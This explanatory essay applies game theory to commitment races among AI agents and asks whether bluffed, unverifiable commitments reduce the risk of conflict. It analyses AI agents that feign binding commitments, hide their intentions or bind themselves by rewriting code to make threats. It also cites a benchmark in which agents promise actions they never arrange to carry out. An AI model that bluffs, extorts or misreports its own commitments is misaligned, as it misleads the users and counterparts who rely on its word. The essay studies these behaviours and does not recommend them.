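# Whether unverifiable commitments make commitment races among AI agents less dangerous

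## Commitment races and the question of faked commitments

A commitment race happens when each agent gains by binding itself before the others do, so all of them bind too early or to incompatible demands. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A commitment here is a change an agent makes to itself or its situation so that it will later carry out a stated action even when it would rather not. Economists studied such moves in wage talks, house sales and military threats before AI safety researchers took up the subject. These researchers became interested because an AI agent, a program that acts on its own towards a goal, might bind itself more firmly than a person can by rewriting its own code or handing over to a successor with fixed instructions.

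The standard model is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other on a narrow road. Each driver most wants to go straight while the other swerves, followed by both swerving, then swerving alone, then a crash. The game has two stable outcomes, in each of which one driver goes straight and the other swerves, and the rules don't determine which one occurs. Collins, in the course text *Strategic moves and commitment*, considers what happens when one driver rips out the steering wheel and throws it from the window. That car will now go straight even if its driver has a change of mind, so the other driver can only swerve or crash, and swerves. The first driver wins by giving up the option to swerve. The tactic fails if the other driver doesn't see the wheel go out, and it fails much worse if the other driver has just thrown one out too, because then neither car can swerve.

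The economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) works out the same logic for dividing a sum. A buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. He can say he won't go higher, but the seller knows he would lose nothing by going back on his word. So the buyer makes an irrevocable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price now costs him more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling then has the two sides bargain by letter, with each commitment taking effect when signed but reaching the other side only on delivery. Both may sign before either letter arrives, and then there is no sale, because each is bound to a price the other cannot accept.

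### Kokotajlo's argument about AI

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo 2019), a post on an online forum for AI alignment research, applied this to advanced AI. Kokotajlo considers consequentialists, agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and give no weight to how their present options came about. He calls them "bullies" because they will threaten anyone who might give in without retaliating, and "cowards" because they adapt to whatever incentives others have set up, even by extortion. When two of them interact, the one that commits first can steer the one that commits later.

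Reputation usually limits this. Even a consequentialist will not hand over lunch money to a schoolyard bully if doing so invites more bullying next week. Kokotajlo is concerned with cases in which the stakes are high enough, or reputation weak enough, that this limit fails. In his account, who commits first depends on which commitments each agent already knows about when it makes its own choice, not on clock time, so an agent can lose the race by learning too much about its rival before it has bound itself.

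The disaster comes when two agents make binding commitments without knowing about each other's. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs with general abilities at or above human level think for a while about game theory, then modify themselves to punish heavily anyone who bullies them. But they define bullying slightly differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet, and neither can back out of a war.

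Both solutions are reasonable accounts of a fair deal. The Nash solution picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side gains in proportion to the most it could possibly have got. They agree when the two sides are alike but can differ when they are not. Suppose two agents divide 10 units, and one of them can use no more than 5. The Nash solution gives each agent 5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the limited agent about 3.3 and the other about 6.7, because the most they could get is 5 and 10 respectively. If each agent holds to the rule that favours it, their claims add up to about 11.7 units, and each regards the other as a bully even though both are claiming only what they consider fair.

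An obvious objection is that capable agents would see this coming and commit more carefully. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early pushes agents to commit while still ignorant. All the agents would do better if everyone learned more first, but each does better individually by not waiting, so an AI may make its most important commitments before it is wise enough to make them well. To the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, he answers that AIs could make devastating commitments by altering code, that some AIs might be hard to retaliate against, and that reputation may restrain AIs less. He adds that bluffing is impossible where agents observe one another's thoughts, so faked commitments have hardly any place in his account.

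*The Commitment Races problem* opens with a warning that its claims are strong, vaguely stated and weakly held, and Kokotajlo does not call disaster the default outcome. Much of his argument depends on his narrow definition of a consequentialist. An agent that refuses extortion on principle, whatever the consequences, falls outside the definition and has less reason to race. This is not very reassuring, because the two AIs in his example became agents of roughly that kind by binding themselves, and their principles then conflicted.

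### Being bound, being believed and being checkable

The dispute over faked commitments depends on distinguishing three properties that everyday talk about commitment conflates. An agent is bound if it will carry out the stated action even when it would rather not. It is credible if its counterpart, the agent that must yield or refuse, believes it is bound, whether or not that belief is correct. Its commitment is verifiable if the counterpart can tell by checking whether the agent is really bound. A commitment is feigned if the agent claims to have bound itself but can still back down.

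An agent can be bound by a commitment that others don't believe. Schelling calls the buyer's device a "needless surrender of flexibility" unless the seller can see and understand it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) likewise notes in its survey of commitment devices that commitment has value only if the other parties believe the agent will honour it. The worst case is a bound agent facing a counterpart that thinks it is bluffing, since the agent cannot back down and the counterpart sees no reason to.

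Others may also believe that an agent is committed when it is not. *Empty Commitments* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, tests whether an agent that makes a promise also makes the tool call needed to keep it. For example, an agent might promise to send a reminder but never schedule one, so a user who believes the promise is relying on something the agent has not arranged to do. The benchmark covers single exchanges in English with simulated tools and does not involve bargaining. It is relevant here because an agent can falsely claim to be committed without any strategic reason for doing so.

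People can believe a commitment without verifying it. Schelling imagines a culture in which everyone treats "cross my heart" as absolutely binding, so saying the words is enough to win the bargain. He also remarks that a man who threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. Bloodshot eyes are some evidence that he means it, though an actor could fake them.

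The hardest case to spot is a commitment that passes a check but still does not bind. The seller in Schelling's story can confirm that the recorded bet is genuine, then offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer and threaten to sell at $16,000 if the third party refuses. Commitments among AI agents can fail in a similar way. In program equilibrium, agents commit to source code and read each other's programs before they interact. According to *Conditional Recall*, this breaks down if the other side cannot inspect the code fully or if the owner changes it after the inspection. Leskelä raises a subtler problem in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*. An agent could secretly alter something relevant in its surroundings and then make its own workings perfectly readable, so that inspecting the agent would show nothing wrong.

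Leskelä distinguishes mechanisms for binding oneself from "commitment ability", the ability to give others a model of one's future behaviour that matches one's own model of it. By this definition, a successful bluffer lacks commitment ability, but the counterpart still yields. The judgement about faking therefore has to consider whether the counterpart believes the commitment separately from whether the bluffer is bound by it.

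### A worked example

Two agents divide 10 units of some resource. If neither is bound, they settle on 5 each. If only one is bound to demand 7, the other accepts the remaining 3. If both are bound to demand 7, their demands total 14 and neither can retreat, so each receives the conflict payoff, c. At first c is 0, meaning that conflict destroys only the resource. The later values, −20 and −100, represent conflicts in which the agents also lose things they already had. All these figures are illustrative, and the results calculated from them are not measurements.

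Suppose verification is perfect, so agents can always tell real commitments from fake ones. Two agents each choose to commit now or wait, and neither can see the other's choice until it has made its own. An agent that waits then sees what the other chose, and yields if the other has committed. Each agent's payoffs are as follows.

| | The other binds | The other waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Bind now** | c | 7 |
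| **Wait** | 3 | 5 |

With c at 0 this is Chicken. Against an agent that will certainly bind, waiting is better, 3 against 0. Against one that will certainly wait, binding is better, 7 against 5. If nothing distinguishes the two agents, the natural prediction is the symmetric equilibrium, in which both bind with the same probability, p, and neither gains by changing. That requires binding and waiting to pay equally well:

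7(1 − p) + cp = 5(1 − p) + 3p

which gives p = 2/(5 − c). With c at 0, each agent binds with probability 0.4. Both bind, and conflict follows, in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of encounters. Exactly one binds in 48%, and in the remaining 36% they split the resource evenly. Each agent expects 4.2 units, against the 5 it would get if both could be relied on to wait.

The 16% arises even though inspection identifies every binding correctly, because inspection comes after the choice, when two bound agents can only learn that they are stuck. The game has two other equilibria, in which one agent always binds and the other always waits, and these produce no conflict. But to reach one of them, the agents need some prior agreement or visible difference that settles which of them gives way.

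A worse conflict makes agents bind less often:

| Conflict payoff c | Each agent binds | Both bind (conflict) | Each agent expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 16% | 4.2 |
| −20 | 8% | 0.64% | 4.84 |
| −100 | about 1.9% | about 0.04% | about 4.96 |

Deterrence works well here, but only because both agents estimate c correctly. If they kept binding 40% of the time when conflict cost them 100 each, each would expect a payoff of about −11.8. The size of the demand also matters. With c at 0, the conflict rate would be 4% if both agents could demand only 6, and 64% if they could demand only 9.

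The value of c depends on what the agents have committed to do when their demands clash. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence), proposes graded punishment. In its example, two agents each commit to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each loss triggers further punishment, but the shares settle at 47% each, a tolerable result for a failed bargain. If both demand 70%, the same rule leaves nothing, so c = 0 again. The proposal therefore reduces the damage when demands overlap slightly but does little for a clash as wide as 7 against 7. The post first argued that advanced AIs would escape the race altogether, then reported a potentially fatal flaw in that argument and fell back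 on the narrower claim that a small overlap need not escalate.

### Two positions on faked commitments

Perfect verification ruled out bluffing, but AI agents may be very good at it. One argument is that this makes commitment races less dangerous. If an agent can easily claim to be bound while remaining free to back down, a rational counterpart will ignore every claim it cannot verify. An agent then gains nothing by really binding itself, so it has no reason to hurry. In the worked example, neither agent could get 7 by binding, both would settle for 5, and the 16% would fall to zero. The premise is plausible. Leskelä thinks that AI systems built by something like present methods could be as opaque to one another as human brains are, and that commitments in general lose credibility when some agents can hide their intentions.

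The opposing worry is that counterparts will seldom face a claim with no evidence either way. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) observes that in most practical settings agents have partial access to one another. An agent may be able to query another without seeing its internals, or know only that they come from the same model family. Partial evidence invites overconfidence, and an agent that trusts a poor check may mistake a real commitment for a bluff. Evidence can also arrive too late. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, gives the example of two AIs that each lock in a demand for 60% before either can verify what the other has done. Some agents will also be stubborn, meaning they are really bound for reasons other than bargaining advantage, such as training, values or error. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that competitive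 training could select for traits such as vengefulness. A counterpart that dismisses a stubborn agent's claim as unverified gets c instead of 5.

To decide between these positions for a particular pair or population of agents, a judge has to answer six questions, in this order:

1. Does faking a commitment gain an agent as much as making one, and at lower cost? If real binding still brings something extra, agents still have a reason to race.
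2. How probable must real binding be before the counterpart does better to yield? That probability is the belief threshold, and it moves with c.
3. If a check exists, how often does it give a false pass, accepting a feigned commitment, or a false fail, rejecting a real one?
4. How well do AI agents detect false commitments in practice, and are they as accurate as they are confident?
5. Do the agents bind themselves before anyone can look?
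6. Would easier verification prevent conflicts, or would it mainly make threats more effective?

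## Compare faking a commitment with making one

An agent has a reason to race only if binding itself gains it something that a lie would not. In one encounter from the worked example, the claimant, the agent that says it is bound, demands 7 of the 10 units. Its counterpart can't tell whether the claim is true, and can either yield and keep 3 or refuse and hold out for 5. If the counterpart yields, the claimant gets 7 whether it is bound or bluffing. If the counterpart refuses, a bluffer can drop the demand and accept 5, but a bound agent has to go through with the conflict.

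| | Counterpart yields | Counterpart refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Claimant is bound** | 7 | c |
| **Claimant is feigning** | 7 | 5 |

Let q be the probability that the counterpart yields. Feigning is worth 7q + 5(1 − q) and binding is worth 7q + c(1 − q), so feigning leads by (5 − c)(1 − q), which is never negative. Against a counterpart that yields nine times in ten, feigning is worth 6.8, while binding is worth 6.3 with c at 0, 4.3 with c at −20 and −3.7 with c at −100. A claimant can tell which is better without an accurate estimate of c, as long as it knows that conflict is worse than an even split.

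### The argument in five steps

The argument that cheap fakes defuse the race extends this comparison to a whole population of agents.

1. Real and feigned commitments look alike, so each wins 7 from a counterpart that yields. After a refusal the feigning agent still gets 5, while the bound agent gets c. This assumes that faking costs nothing and that an agent can back down for free.
2. Binding is therefore never the better choice, and it is the worse one whenever the counterpart might refuse. If counterparts always yielded, the two would tie, so this step also needs some chance of refusal.
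3. No agent binds itself for bargaining advantage. Here the agents must work out the first two steps for themselves and act on the result.
4. Every claim to be bound is now false, and any agent can make one. A claim tells the counterpart nothing, so the counterpart ignores it. This step fails if some agents are stubborn, because their claims are true.
5. Since counterparts ignore claims, an agent gains nothing by being first. For this to restrain anyone, claimants have to know beforehand that counterparts will ignore them. The whole chain has to be common knowledge, meaning that every agent knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

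Game theorists call messages that are free to send and impossible to check "cheap talk", and they call the outcome in which everybody disregards them a "babbling equilibrium". This outcome sustains itself because a claimant that binds itself gets c instead of 5 as long as counterparts disregard claims, and a counterpart loses nothing by refusing as long as claimants stay uncommitted.

In the worked example each agent then gets 5. With c at 0, that is 0.8 units more than each would get in a race between agents that estimate c correctly. The gain is only 0.16 with c at −20 and about 0.04 with c at −100, because at those values fear of conflict already kept the agents from binding often. Agents that misjudge how bad conflict would be gain much more. If they keep binding 40% of the time with c at −100, each would gain almost 17 units.

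The babbling outcome sustains itself, but so can one in which every counterpart yields to every claim. A bound agent and a feigning agent then both get 7, so binding is the better choice if keeping up the pretence lowers an agent's payoff even slightly. Claimants therefore bind, which makes their claims true and makes counterparts right to yield. Agents in that population still have reason to race, even though nobody can check the claims.

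How easily this second state collapses depends on c. If one counterpart in a hundred refuses, faking a commitment is worth 0.05 more than making one when c is 0, and 1.05 more when c is −100. If faking reduced an agent's payoff by 0.5, agents would still make real commitments in the first case but not in the second. Unverifiable claims therefore make the peaceful outcome possible but don't guarantee it, and they do more to bring it about when conflict would be terrible.

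### Why Schelling's buyer binds himself

The five steps depend on an idea in Schelling's 1956 essay, which became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asks how one person can make another believe something, and answers that a true claim is easier to prove than a false one. Someone in good health can show a doctor's report, and a firm with high costs can open its audited books. The house buyer makes his stated limit true by placing a bet, which gives him evidence for his claim but takes away his flexibility.

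If a bluffer can produce the same evidence, committing is a bad exchange. The buyer has given up his flexibility but can show the seller nothing that a liar could not also show. That is why all of the essay's examples of successful commitment, from unions that stir up their own members to governments that tie themselves to public opinion, depend on communicating the commitment persuasively as well as on being bound.

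Schelling also considers a population in which only some people believe that "cross my heart" is binding. If everyone knows who the believers are, the believers have the advantage, because a believer's offer of $16,000 is final, while anyone else who names a price is only bargaining. This suggests that the danger could vary within a population of AI agents. Agents that can verify one another's commitments, perhaps because they share a developer, might race among themselves while outsiders disregard their claims.

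He is less sure of one assumption in the five steps, that an agent always knows whether it is bluffing. His buyer may feel resolved because he is convinced the seller will give in. If the seller does give in, the buyer can say afterwards that he wasn't bluffing, and nobody will learn what he would have done otherwise. The table above puts each claimant in one of two rows, but with this kind of resolve even the claimant may not know which row is right.

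### When backing down has a price

The assumption that an agent can back down without penalty fails more often in ordinary life than any of the others. Schelling points out that a concession can mark the earlier commitment as a fraud and make the other side sceptical of any later one. If an agent bargains repeatedly in front of others, backing down weakens its position in future deals.

Suppose the claimant loses k by backing down, so that it gets 5 − k after a refusal. It will still back down if 5 − k is greater than c, its payoff from conflict. When c is 0, it backs down for any k below 5. If k is 6, backing down leaves it with −1 and conflict leaves it with 0, so its bluff has bound it to fight. The essay likewise notes that a loud declaration can itself be a commitment if the speaker would lose enough prestige by going back on it.

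With c at −20, k would have to exceed 25 to have this effect, and with c at −100 it would have to exceed 105. Reputation can therefore turn false claims into real commitments when conflict is fairly mild, but much less easily when it is catastrophic. Schelling notes that a pledge of reputation works only if others learn both the opening position and the final outcome. The argument depends on agents being able to back down without penalty, which is therefore most plausible in private, one-off encounters.

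A counterpart that suspects a bluff can also make it easier for the other agent to back down. The essay recommends helping an opponent who is ready to concede by showing that a moderate concession fits what he said before, and by not claiming too much credit for it. In the example, this can lower k. Gloating raises k, and if k is already near 5 − c, it might be enough to start the conflict.

Giving in some of the time doesn't by itself discourage both real and false commitments, either. One participant in the discussion under *The Commitment Races problem* proposes that an agent facing an unfair demand should accept it just rarely enough that the demand isn't worth making. Against a demand for 7, with c at 0, the agent would yield slightly less than five times in seven. A bound claimant then expects slightly less than 5, so it has no reason to bind. But a feigning claimant, which falls back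 on 5 after each refusal, expects about 6.4, so the rule rewards false commitments while deterring real ones. To discourage both, the counterpart would have to refuse every time or penalize failed bluffs, and penalizing them brings back the problem with k.

### Parfit's threat-ignorers

The philosopher Derek Parfit examined a similar problem from the opposite starting point in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). His agents are transparent, so everyone can see what the others are disposed to do and nobody can fake a disposition. They are also never self-denying, meaning they never do what they believe will be worse for themselves. He distinguishes a warning, which would hurt only the other party if carried out, from a threat, which would hurt both.

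In this world, Parfit argues, people benefit from becoming threat-fulfillers, who always carry out their threats. Others can see the change, so they believe the threats and give in. He imagines two people on a desert island, one of whom has become a threat-fulfiller and owns a bomb that could destroy the island. By threatening to set it off, the owner forces the other to work for him. Killing the owner would not help, because the bomb explodes unless he regularly dials a secret number. The victim can escape by becoming, just as visibly, a threat-ignorer, who disregards threats even when that is worse for him. The owner then has no reason to threaten him, since the victim would ignore the threat and carrying it out would kill the owner too.

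Commitments can be checked perfectly on Parfit's island, yet ignoring every claim still works there. The same holds in the worked example. If the counterpart will refuse a demand for 7 whatever it sees, a claimant that binds itself to that demand gets c instead of 5. So no claimant binds itself, and the counterpart loses nothing by its policy of refusing. The peaceful equilibrium therefore doesn't depend on commitments being unverifiable.

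Unverifiability removes the temptation to yield to a bound agent. When commitments can be verified, a counterpart can see that the agent is bound and then does better to yield, because 3 is more than c. To keep refusing, it must have already committed to ignoring threats. When commitments can't be verified, the counterpart never sees proof that might change its mind, so it can ignore claims without such a commitment.

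Later in Parfit's story, the owner momentarily forgets that the other man has changed and repeats his old threat to get a coconut. The other man ignores it, as he is now disposed to do, and the bomb kills them both. Parfit concludes that it was rational to acquire the disposition but irrational to act on it in that case. The fifth step also depends heavily on common knowledge, since a single lapse of memory was enough to undo an arrangement that had protected both men.

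When agents are opaque, such a lapse becomes normal, because an agent that ignores threats can't prove that it does. This doesn't matter much against bluffers, who back down when refused. But an agent that has really bound itself, expecting others to yield, can't find out beforehand that the threat-ignorer never will.

### The driver in a blindfold

A commenter on *The Commitment Races problem* pointed out that the other side can always cut off the communication that a commitment needs. In Chicken, a driver can put on a blindfold so that he can't see the other driver tear out the steering wheel. If both drivers wear blindfolds, neither gains anything by tearing out the wheel. The commenter then suggested adding a laser scanner that beeps if the other car has swerved, so that the driver learns what the other car does without learning what the other driver has committed to do.

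Kokotajlo replied that the game remains a commitment race. He argued that a driver with only a blindfold beats a driver with a blindfold and a scanner, so each has a reason to go without the scanner. He added that if both wrongly expect the other to be using a scanner, they may crash. The reader answered that a blindfold only keeps information out and doesn't stop anyone from swerving, and that giving up the scanner helps only if the other driver knows about it.

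The exchange then turned to what Kokotajlo calls the acausal case, in which agents never exchange messages and affect one another only through predictions. In that case, the equivalent of the reader's blindfold is refusing to simulate the other agent. Kokotajlo answered that this works in only one direction, because the other agent can still predict the one that refuses. He suggested that refusing is itself rather like a commitment, since the agent binds itself to act on its prior beliefs and hopes that others will notice and adapt.

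He is right that refusing to look is a commitment, but two agents can both refuse to look without conflict, unlike two drivers who throw out their steering wheels or two agents who demand 7. If both agents wear blindfolds and each expects the other to be free, both hold out for 5 and get it. A race to put on blindfolds could therefore end with everyone wearing one and nobody harmed.

The danger arises when an agent refuses to look at the other's commitments, visibly binds itself to demanding 7, and counts on the other to look. Suppose a counterpart that looks will yield, while one that refuses to look will hold out for 5, leading to a conflict with payoff c. If a share s of counterparts look, binding is worth 7s + c(1 − s), which beats the ordinary 5 only when s is greater than (5 − c)/(7 − c). The claimant must therefore expect more than about 71% of counterparts to look if c is 0, 93% if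 c is −20, and 98% if c is −100. So when conflict is catastrophic, binding is a bad bet even if only one agent in fifty refuses to look, provided that claimants can't tell which agents those are.

Kokotajlo's crash requires two agents that are both this confident and both mistaken. That can happen, especially between agents that have never met, and his reply succeeds to that extent. But it doesn't show that the race reappears one level up with the same force.

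The blindfold has two weaknesses of its own. It preserves whatever its wearer already believed, so an agent that thinks others are probably bound will give way even without seeing their commitments. It also has to be in place, and known, early enough. Schelling makes the same point about anyone who hopes to escape a threat by being stubborn, disbelieving or impossible to reach. They must show this before the other side commits, because "it does no good to be incredulous, or out of town" when the committed threat arrives. He adds that a party known to be unreachable can gain an advantage because no message can deter it from binding itself, which supports Kokotajlo's point about the channel that stays open.

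*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* based its abandoned first argument on a version of the blindfold in which an agent resists acausal influence by not simulating the other agent until it has committed. This protects each agent from being bullied while it chooses its commitment, but two agents that do this may still make commitments that conflict.

Neither side of the exchange fully describes agents whose commitments are unverifiable. A blindfolded agent could look but chooses not to, and that choice is a commitment others might anticipate or try to beat. An agent facing an opaque rival can't see the rival's commitments even if it tries. It hasn't committed to anything by not seeing them, so the rival has no earlier commitment to beat. Natural opacity is therefore a firmer obstacle to racing than deliberate ignorance, for as long as the opacity lasts.

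The absence of a race may not last. A claimant whose binding is visible gets 7 instead of 5, so it would give up as much as 2 units to make itself readable to a counterpart willing to look. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo expects credibility to come much more easily to advanced AI than to people. If he is right, agents could escape the five steps by making their commitments provable, and the race would return.

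### Ordinary bargaining can fail too

If the argument succeeds and neither agent binds itself, the two still have to divide the 10 units. The figure of 5 each was based on the assumption that they would. Schelling opens his essay by explaining why this is hard. At any point in the range where both sides prefer a deal to no deal, at least one of them would concede more rather than lose the deal, and both know it. "There is no resting place," he writes. If two agents each pretend to be committed to 7, and each knows the other is pretending, they still have to settle who backs down first.

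An even split is an obvious agreement for two agents that are alike. Agents that differ may favour different bargaining solutions, such as Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky, even if neither has committed to one. They can also lie about the least they would accept, which can prevent a deal that both would have wanted.

Suppose that ordinary bargaining breaks down with probability d, leaving both agents with nothing. Without a race, each agent expects 5(1 − d). In a race, an agent that waits gets 3 if the other binds and expects 5(1 − d) if the other also waits. At the symmetric equilibrium, waiting and binding have the same expected payoff, so each agent's expected payoff from the race is a weighted average of those two amounts. Removing the race is therefore an improvement as long as 5(1 − d) is greater than 3, or equivalently, bargaining fails less than 40% of the time. This threshold is the same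 for every value of c.

If bargaining fails 20% of the time and c is 0, each agent expects 4 units without the race. With the race, each agent binds itself half the time and expects 3.5 units, and 30% of encounters leave both with nothing. If bargaining fails more than 40% of the time, agents do better with the race, because a visible commitment to 7 at least settles who gets what.

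## Work out when ignoring a claimed commitment is safe

The five-step argument needs counterparts that refuse every claim they can't check, and a sensible counterpart will refuse only if enough of those claims are false. The payoffs determine how many is enough. Let b be the probability that a claimant demanding 7 is really bound. Yielding still leaves the counterpart with 3, while refusing is worth 5(1 − b) + cb on average, which is more than 3 when

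b < 2/(5 − c)

The figure on the right is the belief threshold. The 2 is what the counterpart gives up by yielding to a bluffer. For a demand of x units it becomes x − 5, so the threshold also depends on how much the claimant asks for:

| Conflict payoff c | Demand of 6 | Demand of 7 | Demand of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| −20 | 4% | 8% | 16% |
| −100 | about 1% | about 1.9% | about 3.8% |

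If c is 0, a counterpart can ignore a demand for 7 even if it thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the claimant is bound. If c is −100, it must be more than 98% sure that the claimant is bluffing. Small demands are harder to refuse than large ones because the counterpart has less to gain by refusing and as much to lose.

The threshold for a demand of 7 equals the rate at which agents bind themselves in the race with perfect verification. In both cases an agent gains 2 units if the other is free and loses 3 − c if the other is bound, so it breaks even at the same probability that the other is bound.

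### A few stubborn agents

If every claim were false, b would be zero and refusing would be safe however bad the conflict. But stubborn agents hold to their demands without considering whether to bluff, so some claims are true. Suppose that 2% of agents are stubborn and demand 7, and that faking a commitment carries no penalty, so all the others make the same claim. With c at −100, refusing has an expected payoff of 0.98 × 5 − 0.02 × 100 = 2.9, slightly less than the 3 from yielding. The counterpart should therefore yield to every claimant, although 98% of them are bluffing. Since each bluffer gets 7, agents would race to claim commitments instead of racing to make them.

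With c at −20, refusing the same population is worth 4.5, so ignoring claims is clearly right. Setting b equal to the stubborn share s and solving the threshold for c shows that refusing stops being the better choice when the conflict payoff falls to 5 − 2/s.

| Share of stubborn agents | Refusing is better while c is above |
|---|---|
| 10% | −15 |
| 5% | −35 |
| 2% | −95 |
| 1% | −195 |
| 0.1% | −1,995 |

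Someone who can estimate how bad a conflict would be, but not how many agents are stubborn, can still work out how common stubborn agents would have to be to make ignoring a claimed commitment unsafe. They would have to be a large fraction of the population if two trading agents stand to lose a sale, but one in a thousand may be too many if the systems could destroy each other.

Easy faking does help the counterpart here, because bluffs make true claims a smaller share of all claims. Suppose only 1% of agents are stubborn and c is −100. If every free agent claims to be bound, b is 1%, which is below the threshold, so counterparts should refuse. If a penalty for failed bluffs keeps half the free agents quiet, each remaining claim becomes more believable. Stubborn agents then make up almost 2% of those still claiming, and counterparts should yield.

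But a terrible conflict also discourages free agents from binding themselves. Take the population with 2% stubborn agents and c at −100 again. An agent that really binds itself to 7 gets 7 from the free agents that yield and −100 from the stubborn ones, or 4.86 on average. An agent that only pretends gets 6.92, because it can give way when it meets a stubborn agent. Even an agent that keeps quiet gets 4.96 if the other free agents do the same. No free agent gains from binding itself, so permanent conflict occurs only when two stubborn agents meet, in 0.04% of encounters.

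These two effects depend on different agents' losses. The claimant's own loss in a conflict deters it from binding, and the counterpart's loss lowers the threshold at which it should yield. The worked example gives both agents the same c, but real conflicts are often lopsided. If the claimant would lose 100 and the counterpart would lose only the disputed units, deliberate binding isn't worth the risk, and the counterpart can ignore claims that are up to 40% likely to be true. If the losses are reversed, binding carries little risk for the claimant, and the counterpart must yield to a claim that is 2% likely to be true. Only the first effect depends on agents choosing to bind, so stubborn agents weaken that protection without reducing the danger from the second.

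### When a refused bluffer can keep holding out

So far we have assumed that a bluffer backs down as soon as its counterpart refuses. It could instead repeat the claim and wait. Economists study this situation as reputational bargaining, in which an agent benefits because its counterpart thinks it might be stubborn.

The game theorist Roger Myerson worked out the simplest case in a 1991 textbook. One side might be stubborn, the other is known to be free to compromise, they exchange offers quickly, and both lose a little by delay. The free side then accepts the other side's full demand almost immediately, however unlikely stubbornness was at the start and whichever side is more patient.

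*Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning and Wolitzky, 2020), a survey of this research, sets out the reasoning. A counterpart holds out only if it expects a bluffer to give in soon. Each time the claimant stands firm, the counterpart becomes more confident that the claimant is stubborn, and after enough rounds of this it concedes. Just before that moment, a bluffer knows that it will get everything if it holds on a little longer, so it holds on. The counterpart therefore has no reason to wait for that moment and concedes earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier moment of concession, so the counterpart concedes at the start.

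Myerson's result and the belief threshold give different answers because they apply to different settings. With c at 0 and one claimant in a thousand stubborn, the right response is to refuse under the threshold but to hand over 7 units immediately under Myerson's result. The threshold applies when a refusal settles the matter, as it does at a deadline or in a single exchange of messages. If the claimant can keep asking and loses little by doing so, a much smaller chance that it is stubborn is enough for it to win.

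*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) extended this to the case where either side might be stubborn, which is what a race to claim commitments produces. A stubborn agent in this model always demands a fixed share, accepts any offer at least that large and rejects all others. Free agents know how common stubborn agents are and what they demand. Suppose that 2% of agents on each side are stubborn and demand 7 of the 10 units, and that a unit loses value at a rate of 10% a day.

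1. Both free agents demand 7, imitating the stubborn ones. An agent that offered anything else would reveal that it was free, while its rival might still be stubborn. That is Myerson's case, so revealing that one is free amounts to conceding.
2. Each agent waits for the other to concede. One more day of waiting costs about 0.3 units, a tenth of the 3 an agent could have by conceding now. If the rival concedes, the agent gets 7 instead of 3, a gain of 4. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the rival has about a 7.5% chance of conceding each day.
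3. In equilibrium, free agents on both sides concede at exactly that rate. If one side conceded faster, the other would simply wait; if it conceded more slowly, the other would give up at once.
4. Every day without a concession makes it likelier that the rival is stubborn. After about 52 days, both agents are certain of it and every free agent has conceded. Any pair still in dispute is a pair of stubborn agents, and it never agrees.

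Economists call this kind of contest a war of attrition. Conceding on the first day is as good for a free agent as any other plan, so its expected payoff is only 3, and the two agents together get 6 of the 10 units. Abreu and Gul show that in a symmetric case like this the total loss exceeds 2α − 1, where α is the share each side demands. When α is 0.7, this lower bound is 40% of the resource. Almost all of the loss comes from delay, since two stubborn agents meet in only 0.04% of encounters.

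Making stubborn agents rarer doesn't reduce the loss. If they are one in a million, the standoff can last 184 days instead of 52, and each free agent still expects 3. Greater impatience doesn't help either, because agents concede sooner but lose more from each day of waiting. By comparison, each agent expected 4.2 in the race with perfect verification and c at 0. Agents that pretend to be bound can therefore do worse than agents that really bind themselves, even though the pretenders almost always reach a deal.

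### When the loss disappears

That result depends on the two sides being exactly matched. Suppose one agent imitates a stubborn type that demands 6, while its rival still demands 7. In Abreu and Gul's model, the modest agent now builds its reputation for stubbornness faster. Its rival would be giving up 4 units a day's wait at a time instead of 3, so the modest agent has to concede at a higher rate to keep the rival waiting. Each day it doesn't concede is then stronger evidence that it never will. The rival falls behind, and the only way it can catch up is to concede immediately in some share of encounters:

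| Share of stubborn agents | Rival concedes at once | Modest agent expects | Rival expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 62% | 4.9 | 4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 5.7 | 4 |
| 1 in a million | 97% | 5.9 | 4 |

The modest agent gets much more than 3 by demanding less, and the waste shrinks as stubborn agents become rare. Patience and a higher initial chance of being stubborn strengthen an agent in the same way.

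This result rests on a finding in Kambe's *Bargaining with Imperfect Commitment* (1994), which builds on an early draft of Abreu and Gul's paper. In Kambe's model, agents choose any opening demand and then, with a known probability, become stuck with it. Fanning and Wolitzky report that such agents choose demands that add up to exactly the whole resource, so they agree immediately even if getting stuck is quite likely. Abreu and Gul reach a similar conclusion in their model when there are so many kinds of stubborn agents that a free agent can imitate almost any demand. As stubborn agents become rare, equally patient agents split the resource evenly and the delay vanishes.

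Even without that variety, the delay shrinks to zero as stubborn agents become rarer, unless the two sides tie. They tie when each side's impatience, divided by the share it would leave the other, is the same for both. Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel studied a symmetric case where this happens. Their agents copy the lowest stubborn demand above one half, and the loss of 2α − 1 remains however rare stubborn agents become. Abreu and Gul reply that such ties are exceptional.

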